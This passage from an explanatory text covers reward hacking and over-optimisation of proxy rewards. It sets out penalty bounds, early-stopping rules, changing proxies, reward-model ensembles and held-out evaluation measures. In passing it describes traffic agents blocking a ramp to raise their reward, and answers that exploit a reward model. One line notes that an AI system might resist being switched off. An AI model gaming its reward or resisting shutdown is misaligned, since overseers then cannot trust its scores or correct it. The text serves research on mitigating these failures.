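Training with any of the penalties did far better than training on the proxy alone. In the insulin task, nearly all the improvement came from comparing visits, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27.

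These figures are for each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that designers can't do this when they don't know the true reward.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Training against the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation, as Liu and colleagues do, leads to a slightly different bound in the same units:

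G ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

For a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two bounds are:

| Distance D | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The newer bound is never lower than the older one, but both reach zero at the same distance. It therefore guarantees a larger gain where the designer already had a guarantee, but doesn't extend how far the policy can move. The bounds differ most at a distance of 1, because a policy at that distance can raise the proxy by a full standard deviation only by shifting its visits in exact proportion to the proxy score, which makes the true gain exactly 0.8.

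In tests, Liu and colleagues' policies did better than the earlier method's under the worst-case reward and about as well under the true reward. The earlier method uses a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the base policy does. Liu and colleagues found that this network had been trained too little, so some policies still entered situations that the base policy rarely or never visited, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Training the network for longer made this less common.

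Nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation between the proxy and the target. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin because the resulting policies had the best worst-case return. This may be a sensible way to set up training, but it doesn't estimate the actual correlation, and the guarantee holds only if the actual correlation is at least as high as the chosen value.

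### Stopping early

A designer can also limit optimisation by stopping it. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop from the angle between the two rewards. The designer chooses an angle θ and assumes that the true reward is no further than this from the proxy. Training stops as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (change in visit counts) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward).

A step at an angle φ to the proxy raises the proxy by cos φ times the proxy's size for each unit of change. The step would lower at least one possible true reward exactly when φ + θ is more than 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ being less than sin θ.

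In the cleaning example with one hour to divide, an hour of sweeping is worth 2 under the proxy and an hour of mopping is worth 1, but the true values are 1 and 2. The angle θ between them is about 37°, and sin θ is 0.6. The proxy's size is √(2² + 1²), or 2.24, so the threshold is 2.24 × 0.6, or 1.34. While the agent has spare time, each unit of change raises the proxy reward by 2.24. Once the hour is full and sweeping has to replace mopping, the gain drops to 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training. The true reward is then 1.33, compared with 1 if training continued until the whole hour went to sweeping.

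The same caution sacrifices reward when the proxy is better than the designer can prove. If the true values are 2 and 1.5, the real angle is only about 10°, and continuing would raise the true reward from 1.83 to 2, but a designer who can't rule out an angle of 37° still stops at 1.83.

In Karwowski and colleagues' simulated worlds, the stopping rule prevented every decline in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. If θ is set too low, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the proxy was learned, or by having experts judge a sample of outcomes.

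Neth proposes a weaker rule that needs no angle. The designer optimises the best available proxy, stops when they see things getting worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The designer needs only a sense of whether the true utility is going up or down.

The weaker rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, because utility may fall from the first step. The loss also depends on how quickly someone notices. A research department that publishes too many minor papers may not see its reputation suffer for years. The traffic agents did their damage all at once when they switched to blocking the ramp. Neth adds that a decline in utility may have another cause, such as a natural disaster, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

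### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no one can know beforehand how much optimisation is too much. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers can't write down everything they want, so the objective differs from their intent. Training on limited data with limited computing power adds further errors.
2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, and later work that extends them, suggest that the effect of strong optimisation depends on whether very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal itself.
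3. Since no one can express the goal mathematically, no one can know how common these extremes are.
4. The point at which optimisation becomes harmful is therefore unknown in advance, and developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation.

The glitchy scorer, which failed without warning under heavier selection, supports part of this argument.

But the third step is too strong. People can often judge outcomes they can't define, and a sample of judgements gives some information about large errors. Predictions beyond the fitted range are also possible, though they can fail, especially with a different system. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, for example, held far beyond the range they fitted it to.

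A designer can also stay below the breaking point without finding it. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, any distance below 2.78 guarantees an improvement, however the errors are distributed. But the correlation itself is hard to establish, because the rarest errors may lower it without appearing in the sample.

Maier and colleagues go further and call harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow in the many respects the objective leaves open. The mathematical results don't establish this, because they cover particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Also, if a proxy's error never exceeds e, optimising it gives a result at most 2e worse than the best available.

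They suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's size. This has a similar problem, because a designer who knows nothing about where the breaking point is can't tell whether a given limit lies below it. For systems whose failures are visible and reversible, it makes more sense to increase optimisation in small steps and check the target after each one. The argument is strongest for failures that people can't undo, such as permanently losing control of an AI system. No one can safely find that breaking point by crossing it, so developers would need a guarantee before each step.

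### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a changing proxy can succeed where any fixed one fails. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the extra true utility gained per unit of resources used to increase it. At each stage, the proxy contains the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimiser must keep all the others constant. Resources then move from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive one. If compactness holds, this process leads to the best feasible state.

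In their recommendation example, true utility is the sum of four features whose squares can add up to at most 100. A feature's sensitivity is highest when the feature is low. Suppose each proxy is the sum of two features:

| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
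| Engagement and well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The fixed proxy of revenue plus engagement ended at 14.1.

Neth objects that the method requires the measurements that the proxy was meant to avoid. The designer left well-being out because it was extremely hard to measure, but now has to measure it in two of the four stages and keep it constant in the others. The designer also has to know how true utility responds to each feature to work out the sensitivities. If the optimiser doesn't keep the other features constant, the first stage alone drives engagement and well-being to zero and leaves true utility at 14.1.

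The objection is decisive when a feature can't be measured at all, but weaker when measurement is merely expensive. A company that can't survey its users' well-being every day might do so every few months, and change the recommendation system's objective if well-being has dropped. This prevents the company from ignoring well-being indefinitely, though it doesn't guarantee the best result.

### Using several proxies

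If different proxies make different mistakes, the designer can require a system to do well on all of them. One way is to use the lowest of several scores as the reward. Suppose three reward models score these answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Nonsense that exploits model 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
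| Long, polished and wrong | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Ranking the answers by Model 1's score alone would put the nonsense first. Ranking them by the lowest of the three models' scores rules out the nonsense but puts the long answer first, because all three models score it too highly.

If every option has at least one proxy that overrates it by no more than e, then an option's lowest proxy score never overrates it by more than e. It doesn't have to be the same proxy for every option. The guarantee fails if every proxy overrates the same option by more than e, and adding more proxies trained on the same kind of data doesn't fix this.

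Disagreement between proxies has the same limitation when used as a warning sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when the system's estimates of future reward disagree, or when the people who rated the behaviour disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds, but the human raters were simulated. The method assumes that the amount of disagreement limits the expected size of the reward's error. But if every rater prefers long answers, they agree and the error is still large.

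Liu and colleagues also tested a group of reward models on the language-model task. Using the group gave only a limited improvement over the base policy and a lower worst-case return than their own method. A designer who uses several proxies should therefore look for ones with different sources of error, such as a fact-checking program, user ratings and a later record of what happened to those users.

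### Keeping some measures out of training

If developers train a system on every available measure, they can no longer tell from a good score whether the system is good or has only learned to score well. The researchers who trained a small model on summed medical rubrics could see its answers getting worse only because they had kept the physicians' criteria out of training.

The argument for training on a measure is that it may produce more good systems in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two effects:

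odds that a passing system is good = odds before the test × (share of good systems that pass / share of bad systems that pass).

Suppose a developer discards any system that fails, and compare three cases:

| Use of the measure | Good systems before the test | Good systems that pass | Bad systems that pass | Good systems among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
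| Used in training, helps somewhat | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Used in training, helps a lot | 95% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Training on the measure is worse than holding it back in the second case and better in the third, so neither policy is always right. Training on it also saves money, because a developer who holds it back has to train two systems on average before one passes.

The developer can't tell the second case from the third, because every system passes the test in both. To find out how much the training helped, the developer needs another measure that the system didn't train on.

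If the designer holds back the only measure that covers some feature, that feature is missing from the objective and may get worse during training. It is better to measure each important feature in two ways, train on one measure and hold back the other. For the carbon monoxide question, the designer could train the model on a rubric and hold back a second measure, in which emergency workers review a sample of its answers.

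A held-back measure can also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a training method produces only bad systems, and one in ten of them passes. A developer who retrains until a system passes will need about ten attempts, and the system that passes will be bad. Discarding failures selects for the measure's errors, just as choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers does. The developer should count the failed attempts and treat them as evidence against the training method.

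### A completed claim

Even an insufficient measure can support a sufficiency claim if the claim is narrow enough. Suppose a service answers questions about carbon monoxide alarms. Its model writes 16 answers, and the service sends the highest-scoring one that passes every criterion of the improved rubric. If none passes, it sends a fixed message written by emergency workers. The designer makes this claim:

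| Part | Claim |
|---|---|
| Target | The answer gets everyone out and in touch with the emergency services, and contains no dangerous advice, in the judgement of emergency workers |
| Range | First messages in English from people whose alarm is sounding, in the same mix as the test questions |
| Optimiser | Choice among 16 answers from the current model, with no training on the rubric |
| Tolerance | At most 1 per cent of the answers sent are dangerous |

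To support the claim, emergency workers check one ordinary answer to each of 4,800 randomly chosen questions. They find none that both passes the rubric and is dangerous, so with 95 per cent confidence the rate of such answers is at most about 3 in 4,800, or 0.0625 per cent. The service can send a dangerous answer only if at least one of the 16 answers both passes the rubric and is dangerous, and the chance of that is at most 16 × 0.0625 per cent, or 1 per cent.

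A designer who finds 1 per cent too high for an emergency can lower the limit to 0.25 per cent with the same evidence by choosing among four answers instead.

The emergency workers also read 100 randomly chosen answers that the service has sent, and the designer keeps their judgements out of training. If they find four or more dangerous answers, the designer withdraws the claim, because that would happen less than 2 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 per cent. The designer also has to withdraw the claim before training the model on the rubric, since training can make a rare answer thousands of times more likely, not just 16 times.
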